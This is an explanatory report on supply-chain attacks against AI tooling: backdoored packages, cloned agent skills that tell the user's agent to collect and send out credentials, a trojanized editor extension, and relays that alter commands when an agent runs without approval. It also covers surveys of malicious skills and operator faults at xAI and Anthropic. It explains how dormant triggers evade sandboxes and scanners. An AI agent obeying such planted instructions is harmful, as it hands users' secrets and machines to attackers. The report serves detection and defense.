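The best-known conditional backdoor in shared software was in xz Utils, a set of compression tools unrelated to AI. In 2021, a contributor using the name Jia Tan began sending useful changes to the volunteer who maintained the project, and eventually gained the right to publish releases. In February and March 2024, the contributor published two releases containing the backdoor. Part of it was in the release archives that Linux distributions download but not in the public source repository, so someone who read only the repository would have missed that part.

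Besides requiring the login server and the private key, the backdoor had an earlier condition in the build process, which added the harmful code only on certain Linux systems with one family of processors. Even extensive testing of compression and decompression would not have revealed the backdoor, because both worked normally.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who did not have the key, found the backdoor by accident while measuring the speed of a database. He noticed that logins to his test machine took about half a second longer than before, traced the delay to the xz library, and published his findings on March 29, 2024.

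The xz backdoor did extra work at each login attempt, whether or not the attacker was the one logging in, and Freund could measure that work. A dormant backdoor has to match the clean component only in its output, so it can still leave traces in speed or memory use.

The two releases had mainly reached test versions and fast-moving editions of Linux distributions, and nobody has publicly confirmed a victim. If Freund had not noticed the delay, the library would probably have moved into the stable versions that most servers run.

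### Clean versions followed by a harmful one

Developers often use MCP servers to give agents tools for tasks such as sending email. In 2025, the security company Koi exposed an attack through one of these servers, postmark-mcp. Koi found that the publisher had copied code from the official repository of Postmark, an email service, and released it under the same name on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. The first fifteen versions worked as expected, but the next added a single line of code that sent a hidden copy of every outgoing email to an address that apparently belonged to the publisher.

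That line contained no condition. The trigger set $T$ was empty in the clean versions and contained every email in the harmful one. An auditor who read the last clean version line by line would have been right to approve it, but that approval would no longer have been valid after the next release.

Koi's automated scanner flagged the new version because its behavior had changed. Comparing consecutive versions works well against this kind of attack, because one added line stands out in the comparison but is easy to overlook in a full review. When Koi contacted the publisher, he gave no explanation and deleted the package from npm. Copies that people had already installed continued to leak email.

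The number of victims is much less certain than the mechanism. The only measured figure is the package's download count, about 1,500 a week. Koi assumed that 20% of these were in active use, treated the result as 300 organizations, and multiplied by 10 to 50 emails a day to get 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails daily. Koi, which sells protection against such packages, acknowledges that this is guesswork. It gives no basis for the 20%, and one organization can account for many downloads.

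Agent skills have followed the same pattern on a larger scale. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* summarizes research that the security company Zenity Labs released in August 2026. Zenity studied skills.sh, a public skill registry owned by the cloud company Vercel. Attackers had copied existing skills and published them under similar names. The copies did nothing harmful until they had gained many installs. The attackers then updated them with instructions for the user's agent to collect cloud credentials, login keys, database passwords and configuration files and send them to the attackers.

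The attackers in this campaign delayed the malicious behavior by publishing it in a later update. They presumably watched the install counts to decide when to release it, so no analysis of the early versions could have revealed what was coming. The payload was also unusual in that the user's own agent did the stealing, with whatever access the user had given it.

One family of related skills had more than 1.7 million installs. That total counts installs rather than people, and Zenity could not determine how many people the campaign had harmed. It's also unclear how many installs received the harmful update, since some users may have tried an early copy and abandoned it. Zenity found dozens of other skills with malicious or dangerous behavior, and about 30% of the dangerous skills it identified used an agent, either Claude Code or OpenClaw, to install malware.

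Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills that Zenity reported, but users have to delete their installed copies themselves. Zenity also found hundreds of empty packages, and it believes attackers were reserving the names for later use. Because these packages are empty, they pass any audit of their contents.

### Attacks that ran at once

In early 2026, attackers published harmful releases of two widely used Python packages, LiteLLM and Telnyx. LiteLLM lets a program call models from many companies through one interface, and Telnyx is a communications company's library. The most reliable account comes from the Python Package Index (PyPI), the registry that distributed the releases and has their upload times and download records.

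PyPI's *Incident Report* traces both attacks to a stolen token, a key that lets its holder upload new releases. The token leaked through a compromised copy of Trivy, a security scanner. The harmful releases ran when installed, collected credentials and sensitive files, and sent them to a remote server.

PyPI says most malware on the registry arrives in new packages, which attackers have to persuade people to install. These attacks instead put malware in packages that people already trusted and installed routinely. The attackers could then use any publishing tokens among the stolen credentials to compromise more packages and repeat the process.

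Because the malware ran immediately, people noticed it quickly. The first report about LiteLLM reached PyPI 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, and PyPI quarantined the releases 1 hour and 12 minutes later. Thirteen users reported the package. Telnyx stayed available for 3 hours and 42 minutes, until reports from a group of trusted researchers triggered an automatic quarantine.

The harmful LiteLLM releases were downloaded more than 119,000 times in about two and a half hours. LiteLLM normally has 15 to 20 million installs a week, or about 260,000 over the same period. PyPI concludes that between 40% and 50% of installs took the newest version instead of a version fixed in advance. Many of the downloads probably came from automated systems that reinstall their software for every test, so the number of affected people is smaller than the number of downloads. But installing the package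 was enough to run the malware, so a download is closer to an infection here than it would be for a package whose malware waits for a trigger.

#### The Claude Code extension

In October 2026, an attacker altered the extension that connects Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to a code editor. The altered copies appeared in the marketplace of Cursor, a popular AI code editor that serves cached copies of extensions from a public registry called Open VSX.

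Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* describes how an attacker reached that cache in several steps. Fireworks, an outside company that Cursor used for training and running models, exposed an access key that Cursor had issued to it. The attacker used the key to copy records of past coding-agent sessions, which Cursor had shared for model training. A small number of these records still contained users' or employees' credentials. The attacker used those credentials to enter some of Cursor's internal tools, found more credentials there, and used one of them to place altered copies of the extension in the cache.

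Open VSX never hosted the harmful copies, and Anthropic did not publish them. An auditor could have examined the extension from either source and approved it, while Cursor's users received different software under the same name.

According to The Hacker News' *Official Claude Code Extension on Cursor Marketplace Trojanized with Persistent SSH Backdoor* (2026), the altered Claude Code extension became active after the editor started and when its panel opened, with no hidden waiting period. It tried to give the attacker a lasting way to log in to the computer. It also sent out details such as the computer's name, the user's email address and the names, but not the values, of settings that might hold passwords.

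One step did depend on the machine. Cursor's *Security notice* explains that turning on the computer's remote-login service requires administrator rights, which the extension lacked on most Windows and Mac computers. The attacker could not have logged in to those machines. The missing rights were an obstacle, not a trigger, because the extension still ran the rest of the payload, adding the attacker's login key, setting itself up to run again and sending its report.

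The altered copies were available for about eleven hours, and Cursor says that at most 5,000 users received them. The company has an interest in reporting a low number, but it also has the server records. Its first notice named only one of the two altered versions listed in its later account. It is unclear who noticed the problem first. Cursor wrote on October 29 that it had identified the incident that day, while The Hacker News credits outside researchers with disclosing it. Jenn Gile of OpenSourceMalware, a group that tracks such attacks, warned that anyone with automatic updates turned on could have received the harmful version without doing anything.

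#### Microsoft's agent-framework

Less than three weeks later, an attack reached orchestration code directly. Microsoft's agent-framework is an open-source Python package for building AI agents and coordinating their work. On November 17, 2026, someone published two malicious releases of the package on PyPI, 33 minutes apart. According to *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026), an analysis for the security company Wiz, both releases installed a startup file that Python runs every time it starts. The malware therefore ran even if nobody used agent-framework itself.

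The malware couldn't run until Python started, which happens constantly on a developer's machine. *Attackers Compromise Microsoft's Agent Framework PyPI Package to Steal Cloud Credentials* (The Hacker News, 2026) quotes the security company Endor Labs as noting that even Python's own package installer would trigger it. Anyone who installed a harmful release in a monitored environment and then started Python for any reason would have had a chance to see the malware run.

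Some branches in the payload did depend on the environment. In certain automated build systems, the malware requested new access tokens from Microsoft's cloud service as well as stealing the credentials already on the machine. These branches affected what the malware could take, but not whether it ran. A tool that counted suspicious conditions in the code might classify agent-framework as a conditional attack and mislead an auditor about how hard it was to expose.

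It is not known how the attacker gained permission to publish. KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026) reported that, as of November 22, Microsoft had not explained what happened. Read found no matching release in Microsoft's source repository, which is the kind of mismatch that provenance checks are meant to detect. The first harmful release also came in only one of the two formats that Microsoft normally publishes together, which suggests that someone built it elsewhere and uploaded it directly.

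Both releases were gone from PyPI within an hour, and eight security companies had published reports by the next day. The package has about 41,000 downloads a week, or roughly 220 in an average 55 minutes. The attacker used a free public service to receive the stolen data, and Wiz confirmed that it captured at most 50 transmissions, which is a firmer limit than the download estimate. Some of those may have come from researchers testing the malware, or from the same machine, since the malware ran every time Python started. The harm could still be serious, because a single transmission could contain working keys to a company's cloud systems.

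Both this attacker and the one who altered the Claude Code extension used names that suggested telemetry, the routine reports that software sends to its developer. Many developer tools send such reports, so an administrator who sees the traffic may think it is normal.

### Packages that checked their surroundings

Earlier in 2026, attackers stole the publishing token for durabletask, another Microsoft package on PyPI, and added code to the package. The security company Aikido found that this code ran when a program loaded the package, but only if the machine was running Linux.

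The attackers may have added this condition for practical reasons rather than to hide anything, since many servers run Linux and the next stage of the malware may not have worked on other systems. Either way, a tester who loaded the package on a Mac would have seen normal behavior and could have concluded that it was safe.

The DevGating packages used a condition that is much harder to explain innocently. The Hacker News' *8 Malicious PyPI Packages Use Python Dependencies as Keys* (2026) reports the security company Island's findings on eight packages that appeared on PyPI in four waves, starting on September 25, 2026. The packages looked like small, general-purpose tools, such as a web reader and a mail parser. A developer building an AI system in Python could install them like any other package, although they are not AI components.

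The payload in these packages is encrypted. The malware checks whether the running program has already loaded part of a popular library for making web requests, and derives the decryption key from that part. If the program hasn't loaded it, the payload stays encrypted. Real applications have often loaded this library, but a scanner that tests the package alone usually has not.

The attacker also split the harmful parts between two packages from different accounts, with the encrypted data in one and the code that read it in the other. In the latest wave, the package with the data also would have worked as a mail parser for a developer who tried it. An auditor who examined only one package would have missed how the two worked together, and removing one from PyPI would have left the other available for use with a new package.

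The xz trigger limited the number of victims because only someone with the private key could use the backdoor, so nearly every login fell outside $T$. DevGating can reach many more victims because its condition holds in a large share of real projects and fails mainly in tests. A trigger can therefore be common in real use and still stay hidden, as long as it is rare under the conditions in which people test the software. An attacker who wants many victims can meet that requirement much more easily than making the trigger rare everywhere.

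After the condition has been met once, the attack no longer depends on it. The malware installs a startup file, similar to the one in agent-framework, that runs it whenever Python starts, even if the user has uninstalled the original package. It then fetches more code from a web page that the attacker can change. An investigator who later examines the machine may find malware that runs unconditionally and have no way to tell how it passed the original tests.

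Island's researchers conclude that such packages can pass code analysis, sandbox tests and functional tests. Island did find these packages, so they evidently did not escape every form of analysis. It is unclear how many developers ran the payload.

### Was any attack triggered by a request to an AI?

The laboratory chat-template backdoors activated when a user's request contained certain words. As of early December 2026, no publicly known attack outside research appears to have done the same.

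The postmark-mcp tool leaked people's emails when they asked an assistant to send them, but the wording of the request made no difference. The request mattered only because it led the agent to use the tool, and an ordinary program that used the tool without any AI would have leaked its email too. The cloned skills also depended on an agent following their instructions, but TechRadar's account mentions no particular question or topic that triggered those instructions.

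The malicious model files that Düzgün found may also have contained a trigger, because the main campaign used an altered chat template. Such a template could check the user's words, but it could also run the same harmful code every time, so an altered template alone is not evidence of a trigger.

Attackers appear to have used input data as a trigger in ordinary software. SafeDep's *Why Does an npm Math Library Need an Encrypted Loader?* (2026) describes a math solver on npm that contains encrypted code. A "trigger matrix", apparently a table of numbers that a program passes to the solver, unlocks the code and gives the attacker remote access. The basic design is the same as in the laboratory, but the trigger is part of a calculation instead of a conversation.

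A phrase in a request would rarely be the trigger in the incidents known so far, because nearly all of them involved stealing credentials or gaining access to machines. Most developers' machines have something worth stealing on any day, so an attacker with that aim gains little by waiting for a user to mention a certain subject. A phrase trigger is more useful to someone who wants to change an AI's answers about one product, person or topic.

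Such an attack would also be less likely to be publicly reported. A stolen key can lead to a visible break-in, and malware that contacts an unknown server can set off an alarm. But a wrong answer from a language model looks like an ordinary mistake, so few users would report it to a package registry as malware. The lack of public cases could therefore mean either that these attacks are rare or that they happen and nobody recognizes them.

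### How long the attacks lasted

The attacks on LiteLLM, Telnyx, the Claude Code extension and agent-framework each lasted less than half a day. The conditional attacks with known dates lasted much longer. The first harmful xz release was available for about five weeks before Freund's report, and the DevGating campaign was still active more than two months after it began.

The triggers probably account for only part of this difference. LiteLLM has millions of installs a week, so many people could notice a problem, while an obscure mail parser may have almost no users who would look. The type of payload also matters. postmark-mcp had no trigger, but it secretly copied emails, which caused no errors and didn't disturb the sender. Koi's scanner flagged it. The comparison also leaves out undiscovered attacks, and successful conditional attacks are more likely to be among them.

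The difference in duration affects which precautions work. PyPI recommends a "dependency cooldown", a setting that makes an installer ignore releases younger than a chosen age, such as three days. A three-day cooldown would have kept the harmful LiteLLM, Telnyx and agent-framework releases off any machine that used it, because PyPI quarantined them all within hours. It would have been too short to stop xz or the DevGating packages that stayed available for more than three days.

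A cooldown works only if someone else installs the new release, sees the harm and reports it before the delay ends. A trigger that keeps the payload dormant for those early users and for scanners defeats the cooldown, because the delay passes without anyone discovering the harm. The delay also holds back urgent security fixes, so PyPI advises organizations to combine it with a scan for known vulnerabilities and to let those fixes through early.

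## How common are malicious add-ons, and how many wait for a condition?

Most large surveys of agent skills find that between 0.1% and 0.3% of entries in public registries are malicious, though an audit of one marketplace during an attack in early 2026 found about 12%. These figures include only confirmed cases, and a payload that waits for a trigger is especially hard to confirm. No survey has measured what share of malicious add-ons are conditional.

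### From 98,380 skills to 157

*Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how researchers arrive at such a count. In January 2026, the team collected 98,380 skills from two community registries that do not vet the skills they list.

They first searched every skill for 14 suspicious patterns, such as code that reads stored passwords or downloads and runs a program. They also used a language model to check the written instructions, because harmful sentences vary too much for fixed patterns to catch. This step flagged 4,287 skills.

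The researchers then ran each flagged skill in an isolated container that held decoy credentials, and recorded its network traffic and file access. 762 skills showed at least one warning sign, such as sending out the decoy credentials or contacting an undocumented address. Two reviewers independently examined the logs and code of each, and a skill counted as malicious only if both judged it at least probably malicious. That left 157 skills, or 0.16% of the collection. The registries later removed all 157.

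A single publisher, who impersonated well-known brands, made 85 of the 157. Without that publisher the rate would be 0.07%.

### Why the true number is higher

Each run stopped after 60 seconds, so a skill that waited for a later date or a quiet hour would have done nothing suspicious during the test. The researchers also invoked each skill only three to five times. If a payload runs in one use out of a hundred, five invocations have about a 5% chance of triggering it. A language model wrote the test inputs from each skill's description, which makes an unrelated trigger phrase even less likely to appear.

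The researchers never ran the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern, apart from about 150 that they used as harmless examples when testing their method. Even if those had been a random sample and all clean, that result would be consistent with up to 2% of the unmatched skills being malicious, or nearly 1,900 more skills.

It is harder to tell how many of the flagged but unconfirmed skills were malicious. Liu and colleagues reviewed 413 of these 4,130 skills by hand and report that 93.2% contained triggers that the 60-second runs had not activated. They call these skills "dormant malware" in an appendix. If the same share of all 4,130 were malicious, there would be about 3,850 more malicious skills, roughly 25 times the confirmed number.

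Other parts of the same paper make this reading doubtful. Another appendix says only that the unconfirmed skills include "an unknown number" of dormant threats. The main text says that most of the 605 skills that showed a warning sign but failed the review were legitimate, such as password managers and security-testing tools. These legitimate skills alone would make up more than 7% of the unconfirmed skills, yet the hand review classed only 4.9% as legitimate. The high figure would also mean that the pattern search was right about 95% of the time. But the researchers ran the skills because they thought patterns could not separate malicious code from harmless code.

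A more cautious interpretation is that most of the unconfirmed skills contained suspicious code that did not run and whose purpose nobody established. The number of malicious skills among the 4,287 would then be between 157 and about 4,100, with skills containing dormant code accounting for nearly all of that range.

### Other counts of malicious skills

Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MalSkillBench*, started from known attacks instead of a whole registry. They took the names of malicious skills and accounts from public reports, searched the ClawHub marketplace and its mirrors for related skills, and recovered deleted ones from the history of their source repositories. Two researchers checked each skill, and the resulting collection held 703 malicious skills.

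Of these, 607 (86.3%) relied on a fake prerequisite. Each of these skills is presented as useful, but its instructions require the user or agent to first install another program, which is the malware. The skill itself needs no hidden condition. The installed program could contain one, but an auditor who read only the skill would not see it. The collection is narrow, since two accounts published 81% of it. It also can't be used to calculate what share of skills are malicious, because the researchers looked for malicious skills and did not count the harmless ones.

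Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026), in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, scanned 134,934 skills from three marketplaces without running any. A small language model processed each skill, and the researchers measured how much attention, or weight, it gave each passage. A larger model then judged the five passages that received the most. Two reviewers examined 359 flagged skills and classed 131 as malicious, 80 as security tools with both good and bad uses, and 27 as false alarms.

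They could not agree on the remaining 121. Counting all of those as malicious would raise the rate from 0.10% to 0.19%, so a third of the reviewed cases, and nearly half of the possible malicious total, depend on what a reviewer counts as malicious. This method doesn't need a trigger to occur, because it examines the instructions whether or not an agent would follow them. But it mainly examines a skill's text, so it largely excludes conditions in accompanying scripts.

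Two more surveys used automated scans followed by human review. *MalSkills* (2026) scanned about 150,000 skills in seven registries, flagged 620 and confirmed 400 as malicious. The *Technical Report* (2026) on threats in the skill ecosystem, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the security company Snyk, confirmed 76 malicious skills on ClawHub. Its reviewers did not have time to check everything the scanner flagged.

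The highest rates come from ClawHavoc, a campaign on ClawHub that became public in February 2026. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying AI agents, lists the successive counts. Koi found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, the security company Bitdefender later found at least 824 among more than 10,700, and a third count reached 1,184. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), those 1,184 skills came from twelve accounts, one of which published 677. Publishing a skill required only a week-old account and a single file.

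| Survey | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Etteib and colleagues | 134,934 | 131 | 0.10% |
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |
| *MalSkills* | about 150,000 | 400 | 0.27% |
| *Technical Report* | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% |
| Koi's audit of ClawHub | 2,857 | 341 | 12% |

### Why the totals cannot be added or compared

Adding the numbers in the table would count many skills more than once. Every survey except Liu and colleagues' covered ClawHub. *Context Matters* (2026) found that marketplaces also overlap, because many list skills stored in the same GitHub repositories. The *Technical Report* counts a malicious skill again each time someone republishes it under a new name.

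The rates aren't comparable either. Liu and colleagues required suspicious behavior in a sandbox, while Etteib and colleagues required only text that two reviewers considered malicious. The surveys also took place at different times, and the market changes quickly. When Liu and colleagues repeated their collection later in 2026, they found 12.6 times as many skills as in January. A campaign can add hundreds of malicious entries in days, and a marketplace can remove them as quickly.

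A few publishers can dominate the harmless skills too. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) profiled 6,309 skill listings and found an average of 4.1 per publisher on one marketplace and 1.7 on another. It warns that rates on the first marketplace are closer to rates per publisher than rates per skill. The chance that a user installs something malicious depends on how often people install each skill, so none of these percentages measures it.

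There is less evidence about MCP servers. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) examined about 31,000 tools from four registries and detected 18 servers with suspicious tool descriptions, some of which looked like developers' mistakes. A single-day count taken before postmark-mcp's harmful update would have missed that server. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of the official MCP registry, measured changes between versions, which, according to the paper, earlier studies had not analyzed.

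### Relay services that tamper selectively

A relay is a service that receives requests meant for a language model, forwards them to the model's provider and returns the answers. People use relays because they are cheaper or because a provider doesn't serve their country. The connection on each side is encrypted, but the relay can read and change everything that passes through it. It can replace a command the model wrote before the user's agent runs it.

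In *Your Agent Is Mine* (2026), Liu, Shou and colleagues tested 28 paid relays and 400 free ones. According to *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), a close reading of the study, the researchers sent a coding agent's requests through each relay, ran every returned command in a sandbox and looked for unexpected effects. They counted a relay as malicious only if it had changed a command to run the attacker's code or install the attacker's package.

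Nine relays did this, one paid and eight free. Two of the free ones did it only under certain conditions. One behaved normally for the first 50 requests. The other changed commands only when the agent seemed to be running without human approval, and only in projects written in Rust or Go.

Running without approval is a common condition. The same researchers set up poorly secured relays as decoys and observed 440 coding sessions in the traffic that other people sent through them. In 401 of these, the agent was already running commands without asking. The researchers acknowledge that other relays may have had conditions that their tests did not meet.

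Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, found no injected code in 3,332 responses from 20 relays. Assuming the responses are independent, they calculate that at most 0.09% of responses to their requests would contain confirmed injections. But the requests were harmless, separate questions about code and software setup. The researchers did not run any returned commands, include secrets or build up long conversations, and a trigger could depend on any of these.

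The two studies are consistent. In the larger study, about 2% of relays injected code. If that rate held for relays in general, a sample of 20 would contain no such relay about 65% of the time. Wu and colleagues advise against pooling their rate with those of other studies, because the requests and the samples of relays differ.

They did find other unexplained behavior. For one question, the official service reported 36 input tokens, while three relays reported about 4,400. Either a hidden block of instructions or a false token count would produce such a difference. Four relays returned tool calls in the first round of tests even though the requests had disabled tools, and none did so in a second round 11 to 18 days later.

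Another relay matched the official model in the first round but scored about 25 percentage points lower in the second. Some of its answers wrongly stated that recent events had not happened, while other answers to the same questions were correct. That would fit a relay sending some of its traffic to an older model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) also reports evidence that some of the audited services made deceptive claims about which model was answering.

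### How many wait for a condition?

The relay study comes closest to measuring what share of malicious AI components wait for a condition. Two of the nine malicious relays (22%) used a trigger. With so few cases, the true share among detectable malicious relays could be from about 3% to 60%, even if the nine were a random sample.

For skills, Liu and colleagues recorded features that a user could not infer from a skill's description. Conditional triggers made up 18.4% of these hidden features. The share of malicious skills that were conditional may differ, because one skill can have several hidden features and 42 of the 157 malicious skills had none. Among the confirmed cases, two skills were triggered by a codeword, and another downloaded more code only when running with administrator rights, on a production machine and outside working hours.

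ClawHavoc may have included triggers based on a user's words. *ASTELD* reports that one part of the campaign, AuthTool, used dormant payloads "activated by specific user prompts" to give the attackers remote access. If the payload checked for particular words, AuthTool would differ from the incidents described earlier, none of which used such a trigger. But an agent normally loads a skill when a request matches the skill's description, so the phrase could also mean that the payload ran whenever someone used the skill.

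Guo and colleagues labeled their 703 skills by attack method, harmful behavior and payload location, but not by trigger. They also generated 3,214 malicious skills to test scanners, and kept only those whose harmful behavior appeared in a sandbox run of at most six minutes. This would have excluded any skill that stayed dormant throughout the run.

*Backstabber's Knife Collection* (2020) analyzed 174 malicious software packages from 2015 to 2019 and found that 41% checked some further condition before running, while 56% started their harmful behavior on installation. One package first looked up an internet address and did nothing if the result suggested a sandbox. Conditions were therefore common in malicious packages well before agent skills existed, but the 41% figure can't be applied to skills, because many malicious skills attack through written instructions.

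These figures cover only discovered attacks. The conditional share is probably higher among undiscovered attacks, but there is no published estimate of how much higher.

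## Can an operator's own changes and bugs have the same effect?

Yes, xAI and Anthropic have published accounts of changes to their own software that made an AI product behave badly, usually only under certain conditions and with no outside attacker. The table lists eight of them. Nearly all the figures come from the companies, because only the operator (the company that runs the product) has the records.

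| Change | Component | When it took effect | Share affected | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, May 2025 | Prompt of the reply bot on X | When someone addressed that bot | Not published | A few hours |
| Grok, July 2025 | Code that runs before the model | When posts were extreme in tone | Not published | 16 hours |
| Claude, misrouted requests (2025) | Request router | When a request reached the wrong servers | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, later up to 16% | 30 days until the first fix |
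| Claude, stray characters (2025) | Server settings | On some requests to one type of chip | Not published | 3 to 8 days, depending on the model |
| Claude, dropped tokens (2025) | Compiler and token-selection code | With certain batch sizes and settings | Not published | About 10 days for Haiku 3.5 |
| Claude Code, lower effort (2026) | Default setting | When users kept the default | Most users | 34 days |
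| Claude Code, lost reasoning (2026) | Code that manages the conversation history | After a session had been idle for over an hour | Not published | 15 days |
| Claude Code, length limits (2026) | System prompt | In all sessions with the new prompt | Not published | 4 days |

### Grok's prompt and the code before it

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, runs a version of its chatbot Grok that replies to posts on the social network X. For a few hours on May 14, 2025, the bot kept bringing up false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. In one case described in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), a baseball podcast had asked it about a player's statistics. xAI said that an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt, made at about 3:15 that morning, had directed it to give a specific response on a political topic.

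If that description is accurate, the instruction concerned one topic, but the bot raised that topic in response to almost anything people asked. Models were similarly unreliable at applying conditions in Wang and colleagues' template experiments.

xAI's explanation for why nobody caught the change was that someone had avoided the check. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes the company as saying that its review process for prompt changes "was circumvented". xAI promised tighter controls on what its employees can change. It had also blamed an unauthorized change for an incident in February, as The Decoder (2025) points out. After the May incident, it published Grok's prompts on GitHub.

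The July incident began in a different component, the code that runs before the model. In a statement reproduced in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI blamed an update to "an upstream code path" at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, which brought back old instructions about how the bot should interpret people's posts. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, these instructions led Grok to mirror the tone of posts on X, even extremist ones. Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", but a tester who sent it polite questions might have seen nothing wrong.

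Users and journalists noticed both incidents quickly because Grok's replies on X are public. xAI does not appear to have explained why its tests missed the problem with the July update.

In its apology, quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), the company described the cause as "independent of the underlying language model". The change may have been outside the model, but the model still wrote the posts. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that he was not surprised, since developers initially train such models on unfiltered online data. A model with different training might have responded less badly to the same instructions.

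A change to Grok's public instructions is a competing explanation. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that over the July 4 weekend xAI told the bot not to avoid politically incorrect claims. xAI removed that instruction on July 8, according to NPR. The instruction and the upstream code change may both have contributed, and outsiders can't tell how much each one did. Anyone who read the published prompt could see the new instruction, but not what the upstream code did before the model received the prompt.

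### Three faults in Anthropic's servers

In August and September 2025, three overlapping faults worsened the answers of Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) explains them in unusual detail.

The first bug began on August 5, when a router started sending some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for an upcoming version that could process longer texts. It affected about 0.8% of these requests until August 29, when a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across servers made it much more common. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. The router tended to keep a conversation on the same server, so a user who got one bad answer was likely to get more. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted during the incident.

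This fault would have been hard to find from outside. A hundred messages in one conversation would have been little more than one test, because most would have gone to the same server. Even a hundred separate conversations in early August would have had about a 45% chance of never reaching a wrong server. The share of affected requests peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's, where a tester would have needed more than 250,000 requests on average to encounter the fault once.

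Another fault came from a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips. The setting occasionally caused a high probability to be given to tokens that should almost never appear, so some users saw Thai or Chinese characters in an English answer, or obvious syntax errors in code.

The last fault was in the step that chooses each token. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and separate code then picks one of the most likely. Anthropic used a fast, approximate method to find these tokens, but a compiler bug sometimes made the method drop the most likely one. A workaround added in December 2024 for what seemed to be a smaller problem had hidden this bug until August 2025, when engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause.

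Whether the compiler bug appeared depended on how many requests the server processed together and which operations ran before and after. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, so the trigger seemed random to users. Turning on a debugging tool could also make the bug disappear.

Users noticed the decline before Anthropic understood it. Complaints jumped on August 29, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with the routine traffic change that day. In *Model output quality* (2025), its public incident log, Anthropic thanks users for detailed reports that helped isolate the bugs. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, the company admitted that the problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long.

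Anthropic's main explanation, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, was that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation", partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes (Willison, 2025). Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, so the engineers had few examples to study.

Mike Hearn, an outside programmer, thought the problem was more basic. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes him on the "apparent absence of unit tests", which are automatic checks of small pieces of code. He noted that Anthropic's published test for the compiler bug only printed its results, so a person had to judge them. Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the live service. This matters for routing faults because a separate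 test copy of the system may not send requests through the same router.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

The next problems were in Claude Code's harness. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traces a month of complaints to three changes. These changes also affected two related products, but not the API, the interface through which other companies' programs call the models. Someone who tested the same models through the API would not have found these problems.

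On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program appeared frozen. In the company's tests, medium effort had produced slightly worse results with much shorter waits. A message in the program explained the change, and most users kept the new default. But many complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic restored the old default on April 7.

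The second change is the clearest example of a trigger in any of these accounts. Claude Code normally includes the model's earlier reasoning with each request, so that the model can see why it made its previous edits. On March 26, Anthropic released an update meant to save money by deleting old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it deleted reasoning again on every later turn, leaving the model with less and less record of why it had acted. Users saw forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices.

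The trigger set $T$ contained every session that had ever been idle for over an hour, so it excluded any test that ran without such a break. The bug got past human and automated reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and daily use by employees. Hearn's criticism of the 2025 faults was reasonable, but this bug shows that unit tests are not enough if none of them covers the triggering condition.

An unrelated internal experiment with message queuing also made the problem harder to reproduce. Another unrelated change, to how the program displayed reasoning, suppressed the problem in most command-line sessions, even when employees tested the public version. Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause.

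The bug also made Anthropic's servers process more of each request from scratch, because the shortened request no longer matched the copy of the prompt they had stored for reuse. Anthropic believes this explains separate complaints that users were reaching their usage limits too quickly. Even someone who couldn't judge the quality of the answers could measure the extra usage, like the slow logins that exposed the xz backdoor.

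On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction to the prompt that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in its final answer. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. After complaints, the company removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for two models. It withdrew the instruction on April 20. A drop this small is easy to miss because two samples of 500 tasks with a 70% success rate will often differ by 3 percentage points by chance.

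InfoQ (2026) adds that Anthropic's staff were using different builds from its customers. It also describes an audit by Stella Laurenzo, who had no access to Anthropic's systems but had logs of 6,852 Claude Code sessions containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that the agent had shifted from reading code first to editing it first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm all of her claims, but the symptoms in the two accounts match well. An outsider can therefore detect a change in behavior from logs, although the logs don't show which component caused it.

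Anthropic published its explanation on April 23, seven weeks after the first change. Nine days earlier, Fortune (2026) reported accusations that the company had not been candid about changes to Claude.

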